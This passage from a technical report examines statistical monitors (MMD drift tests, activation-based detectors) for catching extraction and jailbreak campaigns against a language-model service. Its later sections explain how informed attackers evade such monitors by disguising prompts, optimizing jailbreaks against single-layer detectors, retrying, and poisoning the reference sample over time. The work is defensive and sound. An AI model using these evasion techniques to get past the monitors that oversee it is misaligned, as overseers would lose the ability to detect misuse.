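| Random samples | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Different user groups | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Different times | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Different regions | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

A fourth measure, perplexity, stayed closer to its value for random samples. The shift over time was larger when the two periods were further apart.

LENS shows that real drift can greatly exceed sampling noise in samples of 1,000 prompts, which are not much smaller than the 1,500-prompt windows in the extraction study. A threshold set from random draws would therefore probably be too low for a reference sample that is several months old. LENS does not show how large an attack must be to stand out, because a MAUVE score can't easily be converted into δ.

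The very low score for regions may exaggerate the differences between places. One of the study's example prompts from Paris is in French, so the language filter was imperfect. The examples from Pennsylvania both ask for a script about American college sports, and those from Massachusetts both ask for a vividly detailed story, so a few heavy users may dominate a region's prompts. An operator could have the same problem if one large customer sends most of a region's prompts.

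### Harmless conversations in Swahili

MOOD, the benchmark of failures that a guard has never seen, also directly tests monitors on harmless but unfamiliar conversations. Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili and measured how many each monitor flagged, with its threshold still set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Monitor | Swahili conversations flagged | Average recall on unsafe conversations |
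|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 0.0% | 38.8% |
| Guard with perplexity | 10.9% | 43.1% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis distance | 98.4% | 44.8% |
| The same, with 20 Swahili examples in the reference | 7.6% | 44.8% |

Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the reference removed most of the false alarms that Mahalanobis distance produced, without reducing recall. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove such false alarms once they have checked that the conversations are harmless.

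The repaired monitor still flags 7.6% of Swahili prompts, well above the intended 1%. If 1% of the invented service's prompts were in Swahili, the monitor would flag about 98,000 of them a day before the repair and 7,600 after it. None of the unsafe test conversations were in Swahili, so the unchanged recall does not show whether the repaired monitor would still catch Swahili attacks, since their language would now make them stand out much less.

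Even 20 examples can help because Mahalanobis distance divides each deviation by the usual variation in that direction. Suppose a share $f$ of the reference sample lies far away in a new direction. Those examples increase the variation there so much that similar conversations score at most about $1/\sqrt f$ in that direction, however far away they lie. With 20 examples in a reference sample of 40,000, the limit is about 45. Feng and colleagues report typical Mahalanobis distances of 50 to 100, so many Swahili conversations could fall within the normal range.

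The same repair would hardly affect MMD, which depends on proportions. If Swahili makes up a share q of the window and r of the reference sample, and nothing else differs, the MMD is |q − r| times the distance between Swahili and other traffic. With 5% Swahili in the window, adding 20 examples to a reference sample of 40,000 raises r from 0% to 0.05%, and the MMD falls by only 1%. To bring it close to zero, the operator would need about 2,000 examples, and would have to change that number whenever the share of Swahili traffic changed.

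An operator can prepare for some changes, for example by adding translated prompts in every language the service supports. But nobody can predict every new customer, file format, software integration or internet joke, so the operator can start fixing the false alarms these cause only after they appear. Someone has to notice that the alarms have a common cause, find a reviewer who understands the prompts, confirm that the prompts are harmless, and then add examples and test the threshold again.

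### Few attacks and many alarms

Suppose a detector on the invented service has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 1% per prompt. It flags 700 of the day's 1,000 attacks and about 100,000 benign prompts. If r is the recall and f is the false positive rate, the share of correct flags is:

$$\frac{\rho r}{\rho r+(1-\rho)f}=\frac{0.0001\times0.7}{0.0001\times0.7+0.9999\times0.01}\approx0.7\%$$

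About one flag in 144 is a real attack. Even perfect recall would improve this only to one in 101, because almost all the flags come from benign prompts. For half the flags to be correct at 70% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.007%.

People who judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy without considering how rare attacks are commit the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this idea to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. In the paper's example, a small installation produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two break-ins. Even if the detector catches all 20, it must wrongly flag no more than about one benign record in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be correct. Axelsson believed that operators would soon learn to ignore a detector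 whose alarms are usually false, even if they had time to investigate every alarm.

With windows of 1,500 prompts and the false positive rate of 0.3% that Liu and colleagues measured, the service would get only about 20 false alarms a day. The number of real alarms depends on how the 1,000 attack prompts are distributed across windows. If they are all in one window, they make up 67% of its prompts and the monitor will almost certainly flag it, so about one alarm in 21 is real. If they are spread evenly, the average window contains 0.15 attack prompts, and the monitor has almost no chance of detecting any of them.

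The 0.3% rate also excludes drift. At the 11.6% rate Khilar measured on real weeks of traffic, there would be about 770 false alarms a day. They would probably come in bursts, because one product launch can shift thousands of windows at once.

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested how false alarms affect the people who review them. Volunteers, many of them students, judged 50 simulated alarms about a user logging in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time. The share of false alarms was 50% for one group and 86% for the other. The analysis covered 51 participants.

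| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms passed on for investigation | 83% | 86% |
| Share of passed-on alarms that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Time to finish | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The base rate, rather than worse judgement in the second group, explains the drop from 80% to 33%. The group averages imply that the first group correctly dismissed about 72% of false alarms and the second about 77%. If the second group had judged alarms exactly as the first did, only about 31% of the alarms it passed on would have been real. The second group also spent longer on each alarm (21.4 seconds against 15.6), which is better evidence that false alarms make the work harder.

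The experiment lasted under an hour, so it cannot show what happens after months of false alarms. It also didn't test false alarm rates above 86%, but over 99% of the per-prompt flags in the invented service would be false. Layman and Roden cite a phishing experiment in which people became worse at spotting attacks once 99% of the emails were harmless. If each of the roughly 100,700 daily flags took 21.4 seconds to review, the operator would need about 75 people working eight hours a day.

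*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course between acting on every signal, which is costly, and ignoring them all. A simple version for a prompt monitor would respond only after two consecutive flagged windows from the same source. If chance alarms are independent, this cuts the false positive rate from 0.3% to 0.0009%. But it does little to prevent false alarms from benign drift, because a lasting change in traffic will usually trigger the second alarm too.

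### Comparing like with like

An operator can remove some drift by keeping separate reference samples for each language, product or large customer. The monitor then compares Swahili prompts only with other Swahili prompts, so a change in the amount of Swahili traffic no longer raises an alarm. The large differences between groups in LENS suggest this could help a lot.

Each group needs enough data, however. An account that sends 20 prompts a day takes 75 days to supply one batch of 1,500, and a new customer has no reference sample. Monitoring more groups also produces more false alarms, and changes within a group, such as a large customer finding a new use for the product, can still trigger them even with separate references.

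Some conditions, such as the time of day, change gradually and don't divide neatly into groups. Cobb and Van Looveren developed a version of MMD that lets the operator name a context that may change, then tests for differences that the context doesn't explain.

1. Record the context of every prompt in the reference sample and the window, for example the hour and the type of customer.
2. Set aside some of the window's contexts, such as a quarter of them.
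3. For each of these contexts, calculate an MMD that gives weight mainly to prompts with similar contexts. For a context of 3 a.m., most of the weight goes to prompts sent at about that time.
4. Average the results.
5. Train a classifier to estimate, from the context alone, the chance that a prompt belongs to the window. Relabel the prompts at random according to these chances and repeat the calculation many times to find the range of distances without any unexplained change.

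In simulations, even a slight narrowing of the contexts made ordinary MMD tests raise far too many false alarms, while the new method's false alarm rate stayed at the intended level. Cobb and Van Looveren also tested the method on photographs from six broad classes, but none of their experiments used text. On the photographs, the method tolerated changes in which classes a model predicted, and it detected changes within one or two classes better than ordinary MMD did. When three or more classes changed, the two methods performed about equally.

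The method needs reference data for the contexts that appear in the window, which makes product launches hard to handle because the first day after a launch has no exact precedent. An operator could use the number of days since the latest launch as the context, but this works only if the new launch affects traffic the way earlier ones did.

A change that the operator permits can also be an attack. An extraction campaign may send ordinary-looking programming questions in unusually large numbers. If the operator lets the share of programming questions vary freely, the monitor won't flag the increase that would have revealed the campaign. Time of day is a safer context because an attacker's prompts still have to resemble what other users send at that hour to avoid detection.

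### Updating the reference sample

Updating the reference sample regularly keeps δ small. Suppose benign traffic moves by an MMD of 0.005 each week, always in the same direction, and G is 0.45. If the reference sample is four weeks old, δ is 0.02 and an attack must exceed about 4.4% of traffic to be distinguishable from the benign shift. If the sample is one week old, the threshold falls to about 1.1%.

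Updating the reference doesn't prevent false alarms from sudden or recurring changes, though. Khilar compared each week's traffic with recent traffic and still found too many false alarms. An attacker could also exploit frequent updates, because any attack that lasts longer than the update interval becomes part of what counts as normal traffic. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a trusted initial reference, controlling what enters it later, recalibrating the threshold regularly, and checking the threshold on recent benign traffic that the operator has held back.

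Another option is to update only when the traffic has changed, rather than on a fixed schedule. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, compared the two approaches using four types of malware classifier and 20 combinations of malware families. Retraining only after a drift detector raised an alarm gave accuracy comparable to regular retraining, with far fewer retrainings. MMD was one of the three drift detectors tested, but a detector based on the share of outliers generally did better.

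Berruz Chungata and colleagues say the whole process can easily run automatically. This works for a malware classifier because any drift is a reason to retrain it, but in a misuse monitor the drift may come from an attack. If the monitor updated its reference after every alarm, it would start treating each new attack as normal as soon as it detected it. The method therefore saves computation, but someone still has to investigate each alarm before approving the update.

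### Alarms about harm instead of change

Another option is to monitor the amount of harm directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that raises an alarm only when a model's average error rate rises above its original level by more than a chosen tolerance, so changes in the inputs don't trigger one unless they increase errors by that much. An operator could apply the same method to the share of exchanges that are harmful.

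The difficulty is that someone has to label exchanges as harmful or harmless, which is slow and expensive. The method therefore combines a few human labels with many labels from a model that acts as a judge. Let h be the human label and g the judge's label, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. In its simplest form, the estimated harmful share from N exchanges without human labels and n with them is:

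$$\hat R=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}g(\tilde x_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)$$

The first part is the judge's estimate, and the second corrects its average error. Suppose the judge marks 3% of 15,000 unlabelled exchanges as harmful. On another 1,000 exchanges, the judge marks 30 as harmful but human reviewers mark only 12. The correction is (12 − 30)/1,000, or −1.8 percentage points, so the estimated harmful share is 1.2%. If the humans label correctly and both samples represent current traffic, the estimate is right on average even with a poor judge, although it varies more.

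The monitor averages these estimates over time and calculates a lower limit on that average that holds at all times with a chosen probability. It raises an alarm when this limit exceeds the upper limit on the original harmful share plus the tolerance. If the true average never exceeds the tolerated level, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a set value, which was 25% in most of the study's experiments. This guarantee differs in kind from an average run length, and it holds however the benign prompts drift.

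In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored a small language model that answered benchmark questions. At each step they used one labelled question and 15 unlabelled ones. The questions became harder at step 200, and the true average error passed the tolerated level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a method that used only the human labels. Alarms came sooner with a better judge, after an average of 450 steps with GPT-4.1 and 509 with a much smaller model.

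The method needs some human labels at every step. Earlier work tried to avoid them, but that requires assumptions about the model that are hard to check. In an image classification experiment, the combined method raised an alarm during the test, while a method without labels did not.

Rare misuse would require many more labels. In the invented service, 100,000 randomly chosen exchanges contain about 10 attacks. If the attack rate doubles, they contain about 20, which is only just enough to tell the two rates apart reliably. Using the judge would hardly reduce the number of labels needed. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for how much weight the judge's labels should receive. For a judge with 70% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the weight is about 0.6%, because the judge's false alarms greatly outnumber the attacks. Reviewing more of the exchanges that the judge flags would make better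 use of human time, but the estimate would have to be corrected for the uneven sampling.

Averaging over time also dilutes a new attack with the harmless period before it. Suppose the tolerance is 2 percentage points and the harmful share suddenly rises by 10 points. After 1,000 normal steps, the average takes another 250 steps to pass the tolerated level, even with exact estimates. After 10,000 normal steps, it takes 2,500. An operator would therefore have to restart the average regularly.

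Harm-based alarms work better for jailbreaks than for extraction. A reviewer who reads the model's answer can often recognize a successful jailbreak even if its style is new. But when each prompt in an extraction campaign looks like an ordinary request, reviewers will label the exchanges harmless, so the measured harm will not rise no matter how many prompts the attacker sends.

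## Attackers who imitate or contaminate benign traffic

Most of the attackers in these tests did not adapt to the monitor. An attacker who knows about it can try to avoid an alarm by making the attack look more like the reference sample or by getting attack prompts into it.

The monitor cannot detect an attacker who gives a prompt an ordinary embedding while keeping its effect. Experiments are needed to show how hard this is. Rewording a prompt may spoil the attack or make it slower, and a monitor that hinders attackers in these ways is useful even if some of them escape it.

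Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, argue that a security analysis should assume the attacker knows how the detector works and that an attacker can usually collect data much like the detector's benign examples. Collecting such data is harder with a chatbot because other customers' prompts are private, but an attacker can approximate them with public chat logs such as WildChat. Many sentence encoders are also public. An operator can keep its encoder and reference sample secret, but shouldn't rely on that secrecy.

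### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers first studied this problem with adversarial images, which an attacker alters very slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. MMD should in principle distinguish a set of these images from a set of natural ones. But in 2017 Carlini and Wagner found that an MMD test with a Gaussian kernel usually detected no difference.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced the failure and traced it to three problems:

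- The Gaussian kernel compared images pixel by pixel, which is a poor measure of whether a classifier treats them alike.
- Nobody had tuned the kernel to maximize the test's power.
- Adversarial images can depend on one another, for example when an attacker makes several from one original. The usual calibration assumes independence and then raises too many false alarms.

Their solution to the first problem is a deep kernel, which compares images using features from a neural network:

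$$k(x,y)=\big[(1-\eta)\,s(x,y)+\eta\big]\,q(x,y)$$

Here q is a Gaussian kernel on the images themselves, and s is a Gaussian kernel on the output of the classifier's second-to-last layer. The small constant η keeps the kernel characteristic. Suppose two images are almost identical, with q = 0.9, but the classifier processes them very differently, with s = 0.1. With η = 0.1, their similarity falls from 0.9 to 0.17.

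Gao and colleagues tune the kernel on part of the reference data and part of the incoming data, choosing the two bandwidths and η to maximize the squared MMD divided by its standard deviation. They then run the test on the remaining data and calibrate it with the wild bootstrap, a resampling method that allows for dependence. With sets of 500 images, the new test detected six kinds of attack more often than the other valid tests. It also outperformed them when natural images made up part of the set.

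An operator could train a kernel on prompts in the same way, without labelled attacks. But if attacks make up 5% of a 1,500-prompt window and half the window is used for training, each half contains only about 37 attack prompts. Labelled examples can also improve the distance. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) describes an encoder trained on labelled prompts to push the embeddings of harmful and benign prompts apart. Classifying prompts by their simple distance to typical examples was 95.2% accurate on the WildJailbreak benchmark, compared with 95.5% for a full classifier. Such training helps most with attacks that resemble the labelled ones.

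Gao and colleagues also tested attacks designed with knowledge of the kernel. The attack images were optimized to lower the test statistic, but the test still detected them. They also fooled the classifier less often, with success rates of 89% for one set and 61% for another, compared with 100% for ordinary adversarial images. However, the attacks targeted a kernel with fixed parameters, while the test retrains its kernel on every new batch. The experiment therefore shows that retraining makes the test harder to evade, but not that the test would work against an attacker who anticipates the retraining.

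### Attackers who know the kernel

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, gave the attacker full knowledge of the test, including the trained kernel's parameters. The attacker could slightly change every item in one of the two sets. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, no pixel value could change by more than about 3% of its range.

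The table shows how often a deep kernel detected that two sets came from different distributions. The last two columns give results for a kernel that Xu and colleagues trained against such attacks by repeatedly generating disguised sets and adjusting the kernel to detect them.

| Data | Deep kernel, no attack | Deep kernel, under attack | Hardened kernel, no attack | Hardened kernel, under attack |
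|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 100% | 19% | 100% | 91% |
| MNIST handwritten digits | 100% | 9% | 100% | 98% |
| Higgs particle physics data | 100% | 3% | 53% | 23% |
| Blob, simulated clusters | 100% | 13% | 100% | 19% |
| High-dimensional simulated clusters | 100% | 26% | 61% | 0% |

Running several tests and raising an alarm if any of them detected a difference helped only partly. On CIFAR-10, six tests run this way had a detection rate of 43% under an attack that targeted all six. Adding the hardened kernel raised the rate to 95%.

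These results don't contradict those of Gao and colleagues, because Xu and colleagues fixed their kernels before the attack. Together, the studies suggest that a trained kernel defends well against attackers who ignore it but poorly against those who know its exact parameters. Hardening can work very well, but it failed on three of the five datasets. Xu and colleagues suggest that too little training data may be one reason.

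Text gives an attacker less freedom than images do. The attacker in this experiment could adjust each number slightly and independently, while someone who writes a prompt has to choose whole words, and each word can change the entire embedding. The attacker could also change every item in the set, but on a shared service most of the prompts in the window come from other people. The image results show that evasion is possible, but not how hard it would be on a language model.

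### Extraction prompts chosen to look benign

Liu and colleagues measured that trade-off for one of their 14 extraction pairs, in which the attacker copies a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They compared the original attack with two versions that select prompts that look more benign. One penalizes prompts that increase the MMD, and the other favours prompts closer to the benign region.

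| Attacker's prompts | Recall at 5% attack | Recall at 10% or more | Copied model's accuracy | Agreement with the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 100% | 76.4% | 78.3% |
| Chosen with an MMD penalty | 70% | 100% | 67.4% | 70.1% |
| Chosen near the benign region | 78% | 100% | 67.1% | 70.9% |

The disguise reduced detection only when attacks were rare, and it lost the attacker about a third of what the attack had gained. The original copy's accuracy was 26 percentage points above the roughly 50% expected from guessing, and the disguised copies' accuracy was 17 points above it.

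The reduction in recall is less certain. If each figure comes from 50 windows, as in the study's standard setup, the detector flagged 42 windows of the original attack, and 35 and 39 windows of the two disguised versions. The difference of three windows could easily be chance, and the difference of seven is not conclusive either.

Liu and colleagues describe this test as "representative rather than exhaustive" and warn that stronger attackers could do better. How much a disguise hinders attackers also depends on what they want to copy. Copying a film review classifier requires film reviews or similar text, so restricting the choice of prompts can make the copy worse. Someone who wants to copy a general-purpose chatbot may not have this problem. In Khilar's test on real weeks of traffic, MMD detected only 1% of attacks that used instructions on many subjects, even though those attackers had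 made no effort to hide.

### Jailbreaks optimized against a detector

A jailbreak might barely change the output of a separate sentence encoder, but to succeed it must change the target model's behavior, which requires some difference inside that model. This is a reason to monitor the target model's own activations.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested whether that difference is enough to catch an attacker who knows the detector. They note that even embedding distance can be almost perfectly accurate on simple handwritten jailbreaks, such as the DAN role-play prompt. They then gave attackers full access to the model and the detector, and searched automatically for prompts that would obtain a harmful answer while keeping the detector's score low.

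The study ran this test on four existing detectors. HiddenDetect compares activations in selected layers with a direction associated with refusals. SaP defines a region of safe activations at one layer, HSF is a small classifier on the last layer, and GradSafe uses gradients, which describe how the model would change if trained on the prompt. Each detector flagged between 3% and 9% of benign prompts. The last row shows the study's own detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK). "Got through" means the attack worked and the detector missed it.

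| Detector | Llama 2: detected | Llama 2: got through | Vicuna: detected | Vicuna: got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 4% | 78% | 0% | 90% |
| SaP | 0% | 62% | 0% | 92% |
| HSF | 28% | 48% | 0% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 50% | 0% | 81% |
| MTK | 76% | 17% | 85% | 13% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks and benign prompts become effectively inseparable at any single layer once an attacker optimizes against that layer. The attack can still be detectable at other layers. MTK therefore uses every layer, and it relies on which stored prompts are nearby instead of on raw distances.

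1. It stores the activations of 800 benign and 800 openly harmful prompts at every layer, using the last token of each prompt. None of them are jailbreaks.
2. For a new prompt, it ranks all 1,600 stored prompts at each layer, with the closest first.
3. It finds the ten closest benign prompts at that layer and averages their ranks. If they are the ten closest prompts overall, the average is 5.5. If 40 harmful prompts are closer than any benign one, the average is at least 45.5.
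4. The averages for all the layers form a list, called the prompt's trajectory. An isolation forest, an algorithm that looks for points that a few random splits can separate from the rest, learns from benign trajectories and scores how unusual the new one is.

Benign prompts tend to stay near other benign prompts throughout the model. In the study's example, jailbreaks moved towards harmful prompts in the middle layers, then towards benign ones in the later layers, as the model got closer to producing a compliant answer. An attacker would have to hide this whole pattern and still get a compliant answer.

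Without adaptive attackers, MTK had an average AUC of 0.94 across ten types of jailbreak and four models, with a low of 0.84. At a recall of 95%, it flagged 5% of ordinary benign prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as one asking for a bomb-shaped cake. The 2% figure may be too low, because those test prompts came from OR-Bench, which also supplied a quarter of MTK's stored benign prompts.

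MTK's results against adaptive attackers are the best evidence so far that monitoring can withstand an informed opponent, but they call for caution. The automated search couldn't optimize against ranks directly because they change in jumps, so it used three smoother substitutes that the study's researchers devised. Judging by the history of the image tests, other researchers may find better ones.

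The "got through" rates are also estimates. Zhang and colleagues multiply the share of attacks that worked by the share that MTK missed, which is correct only if an attack's chance of working is independent of its chance of being missed. Across 27 attack settings on Llama 2, the highest estimate was 19%. In one setting, 38% of attacks worked and MTK missed 48%. The estimate there was 18%, but the true rate could be as high as 38% if MTK missed every attack that worked.

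Attackers can overcome a low evasion rate by trying repeatedly. If 17% of attempts get through and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten has an 84% chance of at least one success. To prevent this, the operator would need to act on alarms from the earlier attempts, which is difficult when 5% of benign prompts also raise alarms.

Monitoring more layers makes evasion harder but not impossible. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes a defence that bypasses the layers most affected by a jailbreak. It stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and preserved normal answers to 94 of 100 benign prompts. According to the paper, however, attacks that weakly affect many layers may escape it.

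No comparable test exists for a monitor that applies MMD to sentence embeddings. A jailbreak can succeed without changing those embeddings in any particular way, so this monitor may be no harder to evade than the four single-layer detectors.

### Attack prompts in the reference sample

Contamination of the reference sample needs no disguise at all. Let c be the share of attack prompts in the reference and ρ the share in the window, and suppose both contain the same kind of attack. Relative to benign traffic P, attack traffic Q moves the window's kernel mean embedding by $\rho(\mu_Q-\mu_P)$ and the reference's by $c(\mu_Q-\mu_P)$. Subtracting one from the other gives the same rule as for the share of Swahili prompts:

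$$\mathrm{MMD}(\text{window},\text{reference})=|\rho-c|\;\mathrm{MMD}(Q,P)$$

The monitor therefore measures the difference between the share of attacks in the window and the share in the reference. The distance between a clean window and a reference with 10% attacks is the same as the distance between a window with 10% attacks and a clean reference. When the shares are equal, the distance is zero, however many attacks there are.

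Liu and colleagues tested this by adding attack prompts to the reference samples of all 14 pairs and recalculating the thresholds. Sorting the results by |ρ − c| shows how closely they follow the formula.

| Difference in percentage points | Attacks in reference (c) | Attacks in window (ρ) | Windows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.1% |
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0.0% |
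| 1 | 1% | 0% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 1% | 5% | 31.0% |
| 5 | 0% | 5% | 59.7% |
| 5 | 5% | 0% | 62.7% |
| 5 | 5% | 10% | 57.4% |
| 5 | 10% | 5% | 62.6% |
| 9 | 1% | 10% | 88.6% |
| 10 | 0% | 10% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 10% | 0% | 93.9% |

The four results with a five-point difference are all close to 60%, although the flagged windows in one of them contain no attacks. At 10% contamination, the detector flagged 93.9% of clean windows and none of the windows in which 10% of prompts were attacks. It still flagged every window that contained only attack prompts, because the difference was then at least 90 points.

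Even slight contamination of the reference lowers recall when attacks are rare. When attacks made up 1% of the reference, recall on windows with 5% attacks fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. The gap in attack share between window and reference shrinks only from five percentage points to four, but the squared distance falls by 36%.

Recalibrating the threshold doesn't reveal the contamination, because contaminated batches resemble one another as much as clean ones do. The operator could detect it by running the monitor on a separate set of prompts they trust to be clean, because the monitor would flag far too many windows from that set.

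On a live service, the alarms may start only when the attack stops, as can happen with a monitor that compares a stream with its own past. An analyst who finds only harmless prompts in the flagged windows may then wrongly blame benign drift.

The formula applies only if the reference and the window being tested contain the same kind of attack. An old extraction campaign in the reference wouldn't hide a new jailbreak that lies in a different part of embedding space, although it would still increase the distance between clean windows and the reference.

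A reference is easier to contaminate when it draws on fewer prompts or fewer users. To make up 5% of a reference drawn from one day of the invented service's traffic, an attacker would need to send about 500,000 prompts, or 500 times the service's daily attack traffic. For a language group with only 1,000 prompts a day, 50 would be enough. A reference built from a single account's history may contain only the attacker's prompts. Separate references reduce false alarms caused by differences between groups, but they are easier to contaminate.

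### Updating the reference without learning the attack

The contamination results also suggest that regular updates to the reference could hide a continuing attack within weeks. Suppose an attack makes up 10% of traffic, and each week the operator replaces the oldest quarter of a clean reference with recent prompts. After two weeks c is 5%, and after four weeks it is 10%. Going by Liu and colleagues' results, the share of flagged windows would fall from about 90% at the start to about 60% after two weeks and almost none after four, even if the attacker changed nothing.

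Kloft and Laskov analysed a deliberate version of this attack, called poisoning. Their detector flags a new observation if it lies more than a radius r from the average of past observations. With a kernel, that average is the kernel mean embedding, so a monitor that scores single prompts uses the same kind of distance. The detector updates its average with observations it has accepted, so the attacker sends observations that fall just inside the radius to pull the average towards a planned attack.

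If the attacker controls all the new data, the difficulty of the attack depends on how much old information the detector keeps. Let n be the number of observations in the initial average and D the distance the attacker needs to move it, measured in radii. If the detector never discards old information, the attacker needs at least $n(e^D-1)$ observations. If it discards old information and always averages over n observations, the attacker needs only nD or more. Moving the average by five radii therefore takes at least 147n observations in the first case and 5n in the second. But a detector that never discards old information also adapts very slowly to harmless changes.

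Honest traffic limits the attacker much more. Suppose the attacker supplies a share ν of the observations. Each attack observation moves the average forward by at most 1/n of a radius, and each honest one pulls it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when:

$$D=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

An attacker who sends 5% of the traffic can move the mean by at most about 0.05 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. At the invented service's attack fraction of 0.01%, the limit is 0.0001 radii.

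Kloft and Laskov checked the theory on real web requests and 20 types of software exploit. The exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to get them accepted. In a simulation of one exploit with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

Kloft and Laskov's main defence is to monitor the false positive rate. As the average moves towards the attack, some benign observations fall outside the radius. When the false positive rate passes a limit, the detector returns to a safe earlier version and stops updating. They suggest holding back new data until there is enough to estimate this rate reliably, for example for 24 hours. In their experiment, the normal rate was 0.1% and a suitable limit was 0.5%.

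This defence is harder to use on a chatbot. The analysis assumes that the average of honest traffic stays in one place, but on a real service it drifts, which also raises the false positive rate. The detector would then stop updating just when it should adapt to the change. An attacker could cause this deliberately by sending harmless but unusual prompts. Kloft and Laskov mention junk data that triggers false alarms as a separate kind of attack, but they don't analyse it.

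Comparing each window of traffic with both a fixed reference and a recent one reduces the conflict. If a window is far from the fixed reference but close to the recent one, traffic has changed gradually. A person would still have to check for a slow attack before approving an update to the fixed reference.

Limiting how much each account can contribute to the recent reference also helps. If the reference takes one prompt from each of the invented service's 500,000 accounts, an attacker with 12 accounts supplies 0.0024% of it, however many prompts those accounts send. An attacker with 24,000 accounts, the total Anthropic reported for three companies' campaigns, would still supply almost 5%.

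Another option is to accept some contamination and allow for it in the threshold. *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2024) describes dcMMD, a test by Schrab and Kim that tolerates arbitrary changes to a share ε of a sample. It adds $2\varepsilon\sqrt{2K}$ to the usual threshold for the MMD, where K is the kernel's maximum value, which is 1 for a Gaussian kernel. Because the guarantee covers the worst possible contamination, the test loses a lot of sensitivity. If pure attack traffic has a squared MMD of 0.2, a test that tolerates 1% contamination can't reliably detect attacks that make up less than about 6% of the window, even with unlimited prompts. Tolerating 5% raises this to about 32%.

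*Partial identification of kernel based two sample tests with mismeasured data* (2023) proposes calculating upper and lower bounds on the true MMD instead of a single estimate. To do this, the operator must know what share of the data is contaminated or estimate it from other data. For a new style of attack, the operator usually doesn't know the share and lacks the labelled examples needed to estimate it.

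## Finding the attack behind an alarm

After an MMD alarm, the operator has to find the prompts responsible and decide whether they are harmful. The operator can rank the window's prompts, group the top-ranked ones, and have a person or a stronger model examine each group. The operator can then label any confirmed attack and retrain the guard model on it, so that the guard blocks similar prompts as they arrive.

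### Ranking the prompts

The operator can rank the window's prompts by the witness function, which is a prompt's average similarity to the other prompts in the window minus its average similarity to the reference sample. Suppose 75 of a window's 1,500 prompts come from one attack template and have nearly identical embeddings. Suppose also that the reference sample contains nothing like them and the kernel is narrow enough that unrelated prompts have a similarity close to zero. Each attack prompt matches 74 of the other 1,499, so it scores about 0.049. A question about baking bread might match 2% of the window and 2% of the reference sample, so it would score zero.

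A medieval land charter also scores about zero because it matches nothing in either sample, but an OOD detector would rank it near the top. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (Dorigo, 2026) explains why the two rankings differ. If an observation replaces a random member of a batch, the expected change in the squared MMD depends only on how far the observation's witness value is above the average. Ranking prompts by witness value therefore shows how much each one contributes to the difference between the samples, regardless of how unusual it is by itself.

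Dorigo, a particle physicist, also simulated an extreme case in which signal and background observations have the same distribution when viewed one at a time. A detector that scores each observation separately does no better than chance. But in each simulated experiment the signal observations cluster around the same hidden point, and a detector can use the rest of the sample to locate it. Extraction prompts built from one harmless-looking template could follow the same pattern.

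When scoring a prompt, the operator should leave it out of the window's average. Otherwise its similarity to itself adds 1/1,500, or about 0.0007, to its score. If pure attack traffic has a squared MMD of 0.2, attack prompts score 0.2ρ higher than benign ones on average, where ρ is the attack fraction. This difference is 0.01 when ρ is 5% but 0.0002 when ρ is 0.1%, so at 0.1% the self-similarity term could push an isolated harmless prompt above the attack prompts.

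This gap shrinks in proportion to ρ, more slowly than the squared MMD. But the chance error in the scores also falls more slowly, as $1/\sqrt n$, so ranking needs a large nρ², just as detection does.

Finding what changed can require more data than detecting the change. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) describes a simulation in which two of five categories drifted. With 500 observations per sample, the test clearly detected the drift, but the method identified exactly the right two categories only 61% of the time. This rose to 83% with 1,000 observations and 98% with 5,000. The simulation used categories instead of embeddings, but it suggests that an operator may need to collect more traffic from the same source to find the cause of an alarm.

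Another approach tests each prompt separately. *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* (2026) describes how to train a classifier to estimate whether a sample came from before or after the change, then test whether that estimate differs from the overall proportion. In the window above, testing every prompt at the 5% level could wrongly flag about 71 of the 1,425 benign prompts, nearly as many as there are attack prompts. The operator would need a stricter level or a way to combine the results.

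The analyst should also read the *reference* prompts with the lowest scores. If the alarm came from an attack that contaminated the reference sample and then stopped, the attack's prompts appear only at the bottom of the ranking.

### From a ranked list to a verdict

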